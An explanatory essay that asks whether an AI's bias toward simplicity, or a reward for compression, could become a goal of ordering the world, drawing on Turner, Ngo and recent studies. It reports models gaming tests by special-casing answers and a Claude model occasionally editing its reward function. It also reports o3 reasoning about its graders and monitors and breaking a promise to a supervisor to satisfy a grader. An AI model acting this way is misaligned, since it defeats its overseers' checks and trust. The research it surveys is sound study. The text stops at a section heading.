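# Could an AI's bias toward simplicity become something it wants?

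## What it would mean for a bias to become a preference

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Training tunes the weights until the network's outputs fit a body of data. Many settings of the weights fit the same data about equally well, and networks tend to end up at settings that compute fairly simple functions, a tendency called simplicity bias. Separately, researchers have built agents that earn reward for compressing or predicting what they observe, or for exploring what they can't yet predict. Both raise the question of whether an AI could come to value order, simplicity or discovery for its own sake, and reshape the world to get more of it.

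This matters because a preference for order is probably not harmless, even if it sounds that way. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, hoped that an AI that preferred to make things simple would love humans because they are such good simplifiers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe this hope in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and reject it using the example of symmetry. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, and people make many symmetrical objects, such as wheels. But an AI that wanted as much symmetry as possible could rearrange a person's atoms into something far more symmetrical. Even if its peculiar notion of symmetry ranked humans near the top, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical human and store the copies using few resources, much as farmers who care about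 egg counts house hens.

A city or a rainforest takes an enormous number of bits to describe, so an AI that wanted the world to have a short description, and had the power to simplify it, would have a reason to destroy both. This argument assumes that the AI already has this preference and doesn't separately care about people. It doesn't explain how an AI would come to have the preference.

### Ends and means

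An agent has a terminal preference for something when it wants that thing for its own sake and would give up other things to get it. It has an instrumental preference when it wants the thing only as a means to something else. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) makes this distinction precise with a toy decision-maker. The decision-maker has a list of actions, a list of outcomes, a utility function that assigns each outcome a number, and a table with the probability of each outcome given each action. For each action, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results. It then picks the action with the highest total.

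Suppose a man's sister has pneumonia. He assigns a utility of 1 to her living and 0 to her dying, and he thinks she will live with probability 0.9 if he gives her penicillin and 0.3 if he doesn't, so he wants to give it to her. Then he learns that penicillin would kill her. He still wants to save her, because that wish came from his utility function, which hasn't changed. But he no longer wants to give her penicillin, because that wish came from the probabilities he has now revised.

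Suppose an AI keeps a warehouse tidy only because tidy shelves speed up deliveries. It would make a mess if that were faster. An AI with tidiness in its utility function would count the mess as a loss and have to weigh it against the faster deliveries.

Someone can want the same thing both as an end and as a means. *Intrinsic values*, a University of Hong Kong teaching page, gives the example of a person who wants to own a dog for its own sake and also for company. An observer often can't easily tell which kind of wanting is involved. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables more, or she may be putting up with them for her health. They construct a simple example in which an agent that mistakes a person's means for ends produces very bad outcomes. Their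 concern is an AI that misreads a human, but a human who watches an AI tidy a warehouse also can't easily tell whether it wants tidiness as an end or as a means.

Real AI systems may not contain anything as neat as a utility function. The AI Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value* entry warns that the concept of a terminal value doesn't usefully apply to all AIs. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) uses a looser notion, in which a motivation toward X is any pattern of computation in the AI that favours the actions it believes will lead to X. An AI could then have a motivation to close every bracket it opens in a piece of code without having any long-term plan. This notion is useful for describing today's models, but a motivation to close brackets wouldn't lead an AI to clear a rainforest, so the worry about order requires a motivation with broader aims.

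### Description length and prediction

Simplicity is usually measured by description length, the number of bits needed to specify something in a given language. A thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a short description ("01, five hundred times"), but a thousand coin tosses generally have none much shorter than the list itself. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) motivates using compression as a guide to learning by explaining that any regularity in a set of data lets someone describe it with fewer symbols than a literal copy would take. The purest version of the idea is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs something. No procedure can compute it in general, so researchers use stand-ins. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) mentions several, including compressibility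 and sensitivity (how much a function's output changes when its input changes a little).

Good prediction makes short descriptions possible. If a model gives an event probability p, an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for that event, which researchers also call the event's surprise. In a town where it rains one day in eight, a forecaster who knows nothing and gives rain and sun equal odds needs 1 bit to record each day's weather, since −log₂(1/2) = 1, or 8 bits for eight days. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 1/8 needs 3 bits for the one rainy day and about 0.19 bits for each of the seven sunny ones, or roughly 4.35 bits in all. The second record is little more than half as long, entirely because the predictions are better. Its average of about 0.54 bits a day is the entropy of the town's weather, which would be lower if the weather were more predictable.

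Nobody can write down 0.19 of a bit, but arithmetic coding avoids this problem by encoding the entire sequence as a single binary number between 0 and 1, whose length is within a bit or two of the ideal total. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) applies this to language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. The loss that training reduces is the average code length, so anyone who trains a language model is training a compressor. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) likewise notes that the performance of such a compressor depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that whoever decodes the text also needs the model, so strictly speaking the total should include the bits that store its weights.

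A system can reduce its prediction error by getting better at predicting or by making its surroundings easier to predict. A language model learning from a fixed collection of text can only do the first. An agent that can act could also do the second. For example, it could move to a town where it never rains and forecast the weather there with almost no error, without having understood anything new about rain. Much of the worry about AIs that prefer order depends on whether a system that training has made good at prediction would ever act to make its surroundings more predictable.

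### Four places where simplicity can enter

For example, a warehouse robot might be controlled by a neural network trained to deliver parcels. Simplicity could come in at four different points, which are easy to confuse.

A bias toward simplicity could enter through the way a learner chooses among functions. Data alone never determine what a learner should conclude about cases it hasn't seen. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's classic definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. A learner with no bias could repeat those examples but couldn't predict new cases. Simplicity bias is one kind of inductive bias, and it can be changed. Teney and colleagues weakened it by changing the small function that each unit in the network applies to its input, which improved results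 on several kinds of task.

The bias can do more than break ties. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, set out a result from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models like neural networks generalise. It compares a simple solution that fits slightly worse with a complex solution that fits slightly better. After n training examples, an idealised Bayesian learner prefers the simple one as long as

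n / log n < (gap in complexity) / (gap in loss per example).

Suppose the complexity gap is 5 and the loss gap is 0.01. The theory then favors the simple solution up to about 4,200 examples and the more complex one after that. The theory describes Bayesian inference, which ordinary training only resembles, though Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network did pass through the simpler solution first. They worry that the simple solution might be misaligned, a crude shortcut that does what the designers wanted in most cases but not all. This is a real concern, but the shortcut need not have anything to do with order. For example, "Deliver whatever parcel is nearest" is a simple rule that would leave a warehouse in disorder.

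A designer could also deliberately favor simplicity by adding a penalty to the training loss, typically for large weights or for a long description of the network. Too strong a penalty stops the network from learning much from its data. The penalty applies only to the network, and its formula has no term for the shelves.

They do appear, at least indirectly, if simplicity enters through the reward. A designer could reward the robot for neat shelves. Or the reward could depend on the robot's own learning. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, Schmidhuber (2007) proposed giving a learning agent a compressor and rewarding the agent for actions that improve how well it can compress its growing record of observations. Since the reward is for improvement, a room that the agent already understands perfectly gives it no reward.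 An agent that wanted this reward would have no reason to keep looking at tidy shelves, and might well leave to look for a mess that it could learn to understand.

Finally, simplicity could be an aim that the trained robot represents and plans for. The robot wants order only in this case. The rest of the dispute is about whether the learner's bias, the penalty or the reward leads to such an aim, which the definitions don't guarantee.

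A forum post, *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?*, shows how easy it is to move from a bias toward simple functions to a preference for simple actions. In its example, someone asks a future version of Siri for a story. Siri could copy one from the internet, or kidnap a great author and force them to write one. The post suggests that Siri would more likely copy, because networks favour simple functions and the instructions for copying are shorter. Its author admits that this claim tends to break down on close inspection. That is fairly clearly because simplicity bias ranks whole functions from requests to actions, rather than the actions themselves. "Carry out whichever plan scores highest" is a very short rule, but under some ways of scoring plans it would select the kidnapping.

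### Simple functions, simple goals and simple worlds

Even if training did produce simple goals, it wouldn't follow that the AI would want a simple world. The goal "maximise the number of different species" fits in one line, but the world that satisfies it best would contain so many different organisms that a full description would be enormously long. A complex goal can also be satisfied by a simple world. For example, a goal could be that none of ten thousand randomly chosen objects should exist. Writing it down would mean listing every object, yet an empty universe would satisfy it perfectly.

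This debate is about order that a limited observer can find. Kolmogorov complexity allows unlimited computing time, so by that measure "the world with the most species" is itself a short description of the forest. A program could contain the laws of physics, the starting conditions and the goal, and search for the answer. But nobody inside the world could run that program, and the forest would remain very hard to predict for any observer with an ordinary brain or computer.

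A simple goal can also require a complex network. "Checkmate the opponent" is a short goal, but a network needs a great deal of chess knowledge to pursue it well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that people who argue from simplicity to what an AI will want usually mean the simplicity of the goal in isolation, whereas training can only favour simplicity across all the weights involved in acting on it. The two may still be connected, since one general goal could replace many special-purpose rules and so use fewer weights overall, but that claim about how networks store things needs its own evidence.

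How short a goal is also depends on the language used to describe it. The species goal is short if the language has the word "species", but very long if it has to be spelled out in terms of particles.

### Telling a preference from a habit

Suppose the robot's owners notice that it keeps straightening the shelves. Four tests would help them decide whether it has a terminal preference for order: whether the robot plans for order, gives up other things to get it, pursues it in new settings, and keeps pursuing it when order no longer earns reward or serves another end.

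If a preference must involve planning, a reflex doesn't count as one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a pattern that makes a robot grab trash whenever trash appears near the centre of its view. This cleans the floors, but if the trash were behind a door, the pattern would not lead the robot to open the door.

When an agent gives something up to get what it is biased toward, it is doing more than breaking a tie. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) put an agent driven by a language model into small grid mazes. When the agent needed a key to unlock a door on the way to its goal, it succeeded every time. The researchers also gave it a maze with two equally good routes, one of which had a useless key lying on it. They concluded that objects like this, which look like goals but do nothing,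 systematically influence the agent. That influence is a bias, but the agent gives up nothing by taking the route with the key when both routes are equally good, so the choice alone is no evidence that it prefers keys. A long detour to fetch a useless key would be much better evidence.

A model that makes a real sacrifice for an outcome wants something, but it may want that outcome only as a means to something else. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested language models on trade-offs in a game, where taking points could come with consequences such as shutdown, deletion or restrictions on the model's abilities. The paper takes seriously the possibility that the results reflect only a concern for points, since a model that is shut down can't score any more. On this hypothesis, models should be most averse to shutdown and deletion, moderately averse to mild restrictions, and more or less indifferent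 to oversight.

Testing an agent in new settings helps show what it is pursuing, because training often rewards several things at once. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, describes an agent that gets reward only when it reaches a goal, where the goal is the only red object. Training then selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Someone has to put the red object somewhere other than the goal to find out which one the agent is pursuing. When an agent in new conditions skilfully pursues something other than what its training rewarded, researchers call it goal misgeneralization. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) stresses that the pursuit must be skilful, because an agent that merely flails has failed in some other way. If the warehouse robot sorted stones by size in a yard full of loose gravel, that would be evidence that it wants order.

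The last test is to take away everything that order was good for. In Yudkowsky's example, a man pockets his car keys to drive to the supermarket for chocolate. When he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, he takes the keys out again. Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, applies the same method to biodiversity, which usually accompanies other things that people value, such as stable ecosystems. He imagines a rare rodent species that makes no difference to anything else. Anyone who still minds its extinction values biodiversity itself, or has another reason that the thought experiment failed to remove.

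This test is harder to run on an AI than it looks. Deployed systems often receive no reward at all, so a robot's continuing to tidy after training proves little. The test is informative only if the robot understands that tidying no longer leads to anything else it wants. Even then, it might continue out of habit, the way people check a pocket for a phone they left at home. Persistence is good evidence of a terminal preference when it is accompanied by planning and sacrifice, but rather weak evidence otherwise.

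### Five answers

Researchers have given five broad answers to the question of whether a bias or a reward for simplicity could become a preference of this kind.

- Turner argues that training builds habits of computation into a system without making the training criterion its goal, because selecting agents for X need not produce agents that want X.
- On a second view, the pressure to compress acts on an agent's goals as well as its beliefs, and could push very intelligent systems toward becoming squiggle maximizers, hypothetical AIs that fill the universe with a small pattern of no value to anyone else.
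- Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes curiosity as a desire for data that an observer can learn to compress better, which would make discovery something an agent seeks for its own sake.
- A theory from neuroscience has it that all action already serves to minimise surprise, in which case a preference for the predictable comes with being an agent at all.
- Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, allow that training could leave an AI with old instincts that it keeps as ends, such as a liking for code that uses memory elegantly, though they expect a superintelligence to do the work of curiosity by calculating what information is worth.

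## The case that a training bias is not a goal

Simplicity bias is a rule for choosing among networks. Training applies this rule from outside, and the resulting network need not contain any trace of it. A sieve lets only small stones through, but the stones have no goal of being small. Anyone who argues that a bias toward simple functions will give an AI a preference for simple things is attributing a property of the selection process to the network it selects. Networks may sometimes acquire such a preference, but showing that they do requires a separate argument.

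Unlike the stones in a sieve, networks can represent goals and plan for them. So the sieve analogy shows only that we can't infer a goal from a training bias alone. Working through the arithmetic for one bias helps show whether a bias is likely to become a goal.

### A simplicity penalty that makes a mess

Suppose the designers of a warehouse robot train it to minimise

delivery loss + λ × (sum of the squared weights),

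where λ sets the price of large weights. Parcels come in crates, and the delivery loss takes no account of what the robot does with the empty ones. One policy (a rule that turns observations into actions) drops each empty crate on the spot. Another delivers just as well but carries the crate back to its shelf, which takes an extra connection from "holding an empty crate" to "walk to the shelf". Both have a delivery loss of 0.10. To keep the sums small, pretend that the littering policy has a single nonzero weight of 3, and that the tidy policy has the same weight plus a weight of 4 for the extra connection. The squares add up to 9 for the litterer and 25 for the tidier. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 0.19 and 0.35, so training prefers the robot that covers the floor in crates.

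Simplicity bias doesn't always favour mess. If the engineers had built a robot that returned crates by default and needed an extra weight to drop one, the same penalty would have picked the tidy robot.

The penalty acts on the weights directly. At each step of ordinary training it multiplies every weight by 1 − 2ηλ, where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the steps. The factor is the same whether the robot has just tidied an aisle or wrecked it, so the penalty doesn't reinforce tidying. The robot can't reduce the penalty by anything it does in the warehouse, short of editing its own weights. An aim of having small weights would itself take weights to store, so the penalty would tend to erase that aim if the aim served no other function.

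The example leaves out that dropped crates might block the aisles. A robot that drops them would then need extra weights to steer around them, so the tidy policy could be smaller overall. More generally, a network that keeps to easy situations doesn't need weights for handling hard ones, so a weight penalty could favour robots that avoid complicated surroundings. A bias among functions can therefore lead to behaviour that looks like a liking for order. But this only happens where order reduces the weights the network needs, and the result might be no more than a habit of avoiding clutter.

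Networks have a simplicity bias even without an explicit penalty. This bias is harder to write down, but it also ranks functions, not the places where a robot might use them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses whether simplicity might also select among goals. Even if it did, that would not make a simple world the AI's goal.

### What reward does to a network

Reward is a harder case for this view because, unlike a weight penalty, it depends on what the agent does. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that even reward need not become what an agent wants. He was disputing an assumption he found in textbooks and in writing on AI risk, that a smart enough agent trained on reward will aim at reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward.

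His argument is easiest to see in REINFORCE, one of the algorithms his essay covers. After an action, REINFORCE changes the weights by

η × R × (the direction that makes that action more likely),

where R is the reward that followed. Suppose a robot picks up a piece of trash with probability 0.2, and a single adjustable number, the log-odds, controls this probability. With η = 1 and R = 1, the update raises the log-odds by 0.8, from about −1.39 to −0.59, and the probability goes up to about 0.36. With R = 0, nothing would have changed. In this basic setup the policy never receives R as an input. R scales the change to the weights, and then it's gone. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to get rid of the suggestion that the agent must enjoy it.

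A training update strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. Turner imagines someone who goes out for pizza after work, thinking that it will be fun to see friends and that the shop is nearby. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which makes those thoughts more likely next time, though none of them was about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, eating it would have strengthened that thought instead, and with enough repetition they could come to care about reward for its own sake.

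He then imagines a human who presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. The AI eventually works out that the button changes how it thinks. Training has strengthened its computations about trash but never any about buttons, so it is unclear why it would seize the button. If it cares about trash being put away, it also has a reason to avoid the button, because it can foresee that pressing it would turn it into an AI that presses buttons and leaves the trash where it is. This last step assumes a fairly sophisticated AI that already has something like a goal.

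Training keeps the agents with high reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't mean they will want reward. As his red-object example showed, training also selects for many other things, and evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that mainly want it. Another objection appeals to theorems which guarantee that some reinforcement-learning algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. These guarantees don't carry over to real life, because a real agent can't try everything and would soon destroy itself if it tried. If they did, Turner points out, a learner would be bound to travel across the world to take cocaine, provided cocaine was rewarding enough.

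Turner limits his claim to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without planning through a model of the world. AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over every computable environment, does want reward, because by definition it chooses the actions it expects to bring the most. Turner suspects the key factor is how much of an agent's computation is search done while it runs. He also expects intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary values around reward.

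Even within these limits, Turner's argument has a gap, because an algorithm with no concept of reward can train a network that has one. A contribution to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of Turner's claim, describes a network trained with REINFORCE which learns that the situation occasionally switches. It changes its behavior after five failures in a row, because by then a switch is likely enough to justify the change. The network behaves like a planner that weighs evidence to get as much reward as it can, although nothing in REINFORCE refers to an environment. So Turner's argument can't rule out that a trained network will pursue reward, but I think it fairly decisively refutes the claim that this must happen.

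### Rewards for learning and compressing

The argument applies wherever R comes from. R could be an intrinsic reward, such as Schmidhuber's reward for compression progress. Suppose a robot receives this reward and finds a lot to learn in a storeroom full of unfamiliar machines. The updates make it more likely to go to the storeroom, turn handles and watch moving parts. The robot might end up just liking machines, and nobody watching it in the storeroom could tell whether it liked machines or wanted compression progress. In a new building with familiar machines and strange plants, a robot that wanted compression progress would go to the plants, but one that just liked machines would not.

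But this reward stops once the robot understands the machines, and plain REINFORCE then stops changing the weights. Many practical versions subtract the average reward first, so a visit that brings less reward than average makes the next one less likely. If training goes on long enough and nothing stays interesting, liking machines or plants stops bringing reward. The habit that still brings reward is something like "go where my predictions are bad but improving", which is much closer to wanting progress for its own sake.

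Turner allows for something like this, noting that a broad curriculum could strengthen reward-based thinking from many tasks at once, while each task-specific habit gets only narrow support. *Physics of RL*, a toy model of how reward-seeking emerges, models a competition between a general reward-seeking skill and a local rule of thumb. Even in a single environment, the general skill can win if it starts ahead and the local rule doesn't improve too fast, or if the two start level and the general skill improves quickly. The view that a bias is not a goal is therefore weaker for agents that must keep exploring than for a robot that learns one storeroom.

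### When a penalty reaches the road

Turner's main example, a trash robot, shows that an AI needn't want its reward button. But on his account, the robot does come to care about tidiness, because its reward tracked tidiness. The computations that reward strengthened activate in a broad range of situations and steer toward a future where the trash is in the can. The example therefore also supports the view that an AI will come to want order whenever order earns the reward.

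What matters, then, is whether the quantity that training uses changes with the state of the world. The weight penalty doesn't, but other simplicity penalties do. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, set out to train agents that use few bits of information from their observations. Their agent turns each observation s into an internal code z, and a second component predicts the next code from the current code and action. The agent then maximises an adjusted reward at every step:

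r + λ × [log m(z′ | z, a) − log φ(z′ | s′)].

Here r is the ordinary reward, φ is the probability the encoder assigns to the next code after seeing the next observation, and m is the probability the predictor assigned to that code beforehand. The agent loses reward for the information it takes in, except for whatever it had already predicted. It can reduce this penalty by predicting better or by going where prediction is easy.

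In an invented example, a car that hangs back in traffic needs 0.2 bits per step beyond what it predicted, while a car that overtakes needs 3 bits and gets 0.2 more reward per step for its speed. With a penalty of 0.1 per bit, overtaking adds 0.28 to the penalty, which is more than the extra reward, so the car hangs back. With a penalty of 0.05 per bit, it adds only 0.14, so the car overtakes.

Eysenbach and colleagues found this kind of behaviour in two simulated driving tasks that rewarded speed without collisions. Agents under heavy compression passed fewer cars and left a larger gap to the car in front. The number of bits per observation rose when another car was within 15 metres, and the compressed agent avoided this by staying more than 30 metres behind. The main limitation they list is that policies using few bits often earn less reward on the training task. *Predictable Reinforcement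 Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization (2023)* describes a method that trains agents for predictability more directly, by pushing them toward paths with lower entropy. The method is meant to make robots and self-driving cars easier for people to anticipate, and the paper reports that agents became much more predictable while earning near-optimal reward.

A penalty that seems to concern only the agent's internal workings can therefore change how it drives, making it give up speed for predictability. That sacrifice doesn't establish a terminal preference. Turner's argument applies here too, since the updates may have built only a habit of keeping 30 metres back. To find out, someone would have to put the trained driver on a road where following closely made the traffic easier to predict, and see whether it closed the gap. Eysenbach and colleagues did test their agents with heavier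 bodies, less friction and missing observations, but those tests measured how well the agents coped, not what they were trying to achieve.

### Models that think about their graders

In 2022, Turner dismissed the idea that an agent early in training would think "if putting trash away leads to reward, then do it". He asked why it wouldn't equally think about the trash room's blue walls. But language models learn from huge amounts of text before any reinforcement learning begins, so they already have a concept of reward. If a model already has thoughts about reward, reinforcement learning can strengthen them by the process Turner described. He withdrew the argument in December 2025 and now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, partly for this reason and partly because models may imitate descriptions of smart AIs seeking reward in their training text.

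He doesn't think the many reports of models cheating on tests show he was wrong. Most involve a model finding an unintended way to pass, such as writing the expected answers into its code, which he distinguishes from pursuing the reward signal itself. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged a Claude model toward editing its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

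An experiment that Turner mentored offers some support for his view of how training works. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong, along with a prompt that encouraged it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing the answer. They discarded every solution that cheated, then trained the model on the honest ones with the encouraging prompt removed. The model still cheated more after training. Half of the honest solutions came with reasoning that mentioned the tests, and 32% came with a stated intention to pass them. Training apparently reinforced this way of thinking as well as the honest answers.

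Turner called the result a win for his view. One commenter objected that the model was trained to produce text that included the reasoning, so it's no surprise that it produced more of it. Turner's original claim was about hidden computations, and training could produce the same text through different computations. The objection seems right, and training on the answers alone would help to settle it. The effect also depended on how much the model cheated before training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less afterward, though still more than after ordinary training on the same solutions.

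The 2026 evidence is harder to reconcile with this view. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks the reasoning of o3, one of the company's reasoning models, during a stretch of reinforcement learning before any safety training. The model reasoned more and more about how its tasks were scored or monitored, even in settings where its reasoning did not get longer overall.

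Reasoning about a grader might not affect what a model does. To test this, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other's reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, on a coding task that it could finish only by breaking the promise. Late in o3's training, the model broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

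The same pattern appeared with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across four stages of training, the model increasingly followed the grader rather than users, leadership or an invented European law. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that these results come from one training run of one family of models, and that their method took a lot of tuning to work reliably.

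Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied the internal activity of coding models. They trained the models on a flawed automatic evaluator and kept a better one out of training. In their main 14-billion-parameter model, the ability to judge whether a solution was correct rose first, then the ability to predict what the flawed evaluator would accept, then reasoning about the gap between the two. All three rose before sustained cheating began. By the end, the model's solutions scored 0.86 on the flawed evaluator and 0.12 on the better one. Removing the matching directions from the network's internal activity reduced cheating and left most of the model's coding ability intact.

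A training criterion can therefore end up represented inside the network and guide what it does. It is much less clear whether these models want the grader's approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both a model that treats approval as an end and one that seeks it to protect some other aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several similar motives are about as plausible as a desire for reward itself.

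It's also doubtful how much of this carries over to simplicity. A model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards gets a higher score, so training strengthens the guessing. But a model couldn't use knowledge of its weight penalty during a task, because no answer it gave would make its weights smaller. The comparison with a grader is closer when simplicity is part of what the grader scores. If a model loses reward for long answers, for example, knowing that the grader scores short ones higher is useful, and training could strengthen that knowledge.

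### What would count against the view

Selecting for a trait need not produce a desire for it, but that leaves open how often it does. A reward that tracks order can produce an agent that seeks order, and so can a penalty on information if the agent can choose its surroundings. With language models, the argument also can no longer depend on the trained system not knowing how its training works.

Turner says he would be proved wrong about reward if a published result showed a system choosing a higher reward signal over a finished task more than 70% of the time across varied settings. The behaviour would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples telling the system to maximise reward, and the system would have to try to influence the signal itself. The promise-breaking experiment comes close to meeting the first condition. When o3 believed that the grader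 rewarded honesty, it usually left the task unfinished, even though its documents described a leadership that wanted it done. But it did not try to tamper with the grader, and the documents may have made honesty more prominent in general.

To test simplicity bias, researchers could train many copies of the same robot on the same deliveries with different weight penalties, in a warehouse where tidiness didn't make the network's task easier. They could then put each copy in a yard of loose gravel, where sorting the stones would use battery and serve no purpose. If the copies with heavier penalties reliably spent more battery on sorting, and planned routes to do so, the bias would have become something like a goal. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because robots that small may not be able to want anything.

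## The case that pressure to compress makes goals simple

Turner's argument is mainly about how a goal gets into a network, rather than what happens to it afterwards. An AI that wants something has to represent what it wants, and the pressure that compresses its knowledge might compress its goals too. The AI could then start training with a complex mix of goals and end with a single, very simple one, even if nobody rewarded simplicity.

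Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, set out this argument in 2024. He was trying to restate an argument of Yudkowsky's in terms that made sense to him, and he claimed neither that he endorsed the result nor that Yudkowsky would. It goes roughly as follows:

1. More intelligent AIs have more compressed representations.
2. An AI's goals are among the things it represents, so they become more compressed as well.
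3. The simplest goals add up scores from many small, separate parts of the world, and apply over an enormous area.
4. So as AIs become more intelligent, their goals drift toward filling the universe with copies of some small pattern.

An AI at the end of this drift would be a squiggle maximizer. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* traces the idea to a thought experiment about an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky has explained that he meant a failure in which people give an AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to them. Many readers had instead assumed that someone foolishly told the AI to make paperclips.

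### Why goals might compress along with beliefs

Ngo defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in the world and take advantage of them. A mind that recognises a cat in a photograph can store "cat" and a few details instead of the colour of every pixel, and a scientific law can replace a huge table of measurements. Ngo doesn't say which part of training produces such compact representations. He claims only that a superintelligent AI must form them somehow, much as a successful science must find compact theories, whether those theories come from debates or dreams.

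It's less obvious that the same pressure would simplify goals, but Ngo gives two reasons to think it would. The first is that goals and beliefs are hard to separate. Wanting a key in order to open a door is roughly the same as believing that the key would be good for opening the door, and even a terminal goal resembles a belief that achieving it would be good. The second is that simple, consistent goals are useful. An agent with many conflicting goals and no way to settle the conflicts will struggle to act coherently, and an agent that pursues its goals hard will keep running into cases that its concepts don't cover. Looking for a principle that covers all these cases simplifies the agent's goals, whereas making an arbitrary ruling on each one would keep adding to them.

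In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt that simplicity would help goals as it helps beliefs. Patterns in the real world tend to be simple, so a learner that favours simple theories will predict better. But unless there are objective moral truths, there is no true goal for an AI to discover, so favouring simple goals won't make it more accurate. This objection doesn't undermine Ngo's point about conflicts, but that point supports goals that don't conflict rather than goals that are short. A person with a thousand strictly ranked wants never has to hesitate between them, even though the full list is long.

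### Goals that add up

Ngo's account of the simplest goals depends on what he calls linear decomposability, which means an agent can score the parts of an outcome separately and add up the scores.

A goal decomposes over space if the agent can score each region separately. "As many gold atoms as possible" decomposes this way because the agent can count the atoms in each cubic millimetre and add up the counts. Justice doesn't, because a cubic millimetre contains no measurable amount of it. A goal decomposes over time if the agent can score each moment separately. A hotel manager can count occupied nights one at a time, but nobody can score the last page of a novel without reading the pages before it.

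Decomposability over possible worlds concerns how an agent values gambles. The toy decision-maker with the penicillin has it, because it adds up utilities weighted by probability. A parent with one sweet and two children may not, if she would rather toss a coin than choose either child, since a weighted average of two values can't be higher than both. Ngo gave risk aversion as another exception, but a commenter pointed out that it isn't always one. If an agent's utility is the square root of its money, 25 coins for certain have a utility of 5, and an even chance of 64 coins or nothing has an expected utility of 4. The agent still adds up weighted utilities when it turns down the gamble, even though the gamble pays 32 coins on average.

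Finally, a goal decomposes over features if each quality of an outcome contributes separately to its value. Someone choosing a flat might add points for its size and its view. A left shoe and a right shoe don't work this way, because each is nearly worthless without the other.

Ngo argues that decomposable goals are simpler because they don't have to account for interactions between parts. Specifying a goal that applies one scoring rule to every part takes only that rule. If the goal depended on how every pair of parts fitted together, it could take a separate number for each pair, and a thousand parts form 499,500 pairs.

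On this account, the simplest goals would also have a broad scope. To pursue "as many squiggles as possible in this room", the AI would need to know what counts as the room, such as whether it includes the cupboard or the space under the floorboards. "In our lightcone", the part of the universe that a signal from here could ever reach, has a much cleaner definition in physics. Ngo first proposed goals with no upper limit. He changed this after the researcher Scott Garrabrant pointed out that unbounded utility functions break the rules of rational choice, roughly because some gambles then have infinite value and the agent can't compare them sensibly.

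If a goal has all these properties, the world that satisfies it best is extremely repetitive. Consider a world of a million cells, each of which can hold any of 16 patterns. An arbitrary world of this kind takes 4 bits per cell to describe, or 4 million bits. If an AI scores every cell by the same rule and adds up the scores, and pattern A scores highest, then its best possible world has pattern A in every cell. Describing that world takes about 24 bits, 4 to name the pattern and about 20 to give the number of cells.

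This result doesn't apply to the goal of having as many different species as possible, because that goal doesn't decompose over space, meaning that its total isn't the sum of separate scores for each place. A beetle adds to the total only if no other place already has its species, so copying the best cell adds nothing. A short goal therefore leads to an orderly world only if it also decomposes over space.

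Even then, the AI wants pattern A, and order is just a by-product. It would refuse an equally uniform world of pattern B, and it would ruin a perfect crystal to get one more A. This distinction would make little difference to anyone living in the cells.

### How a goal could shrink during training

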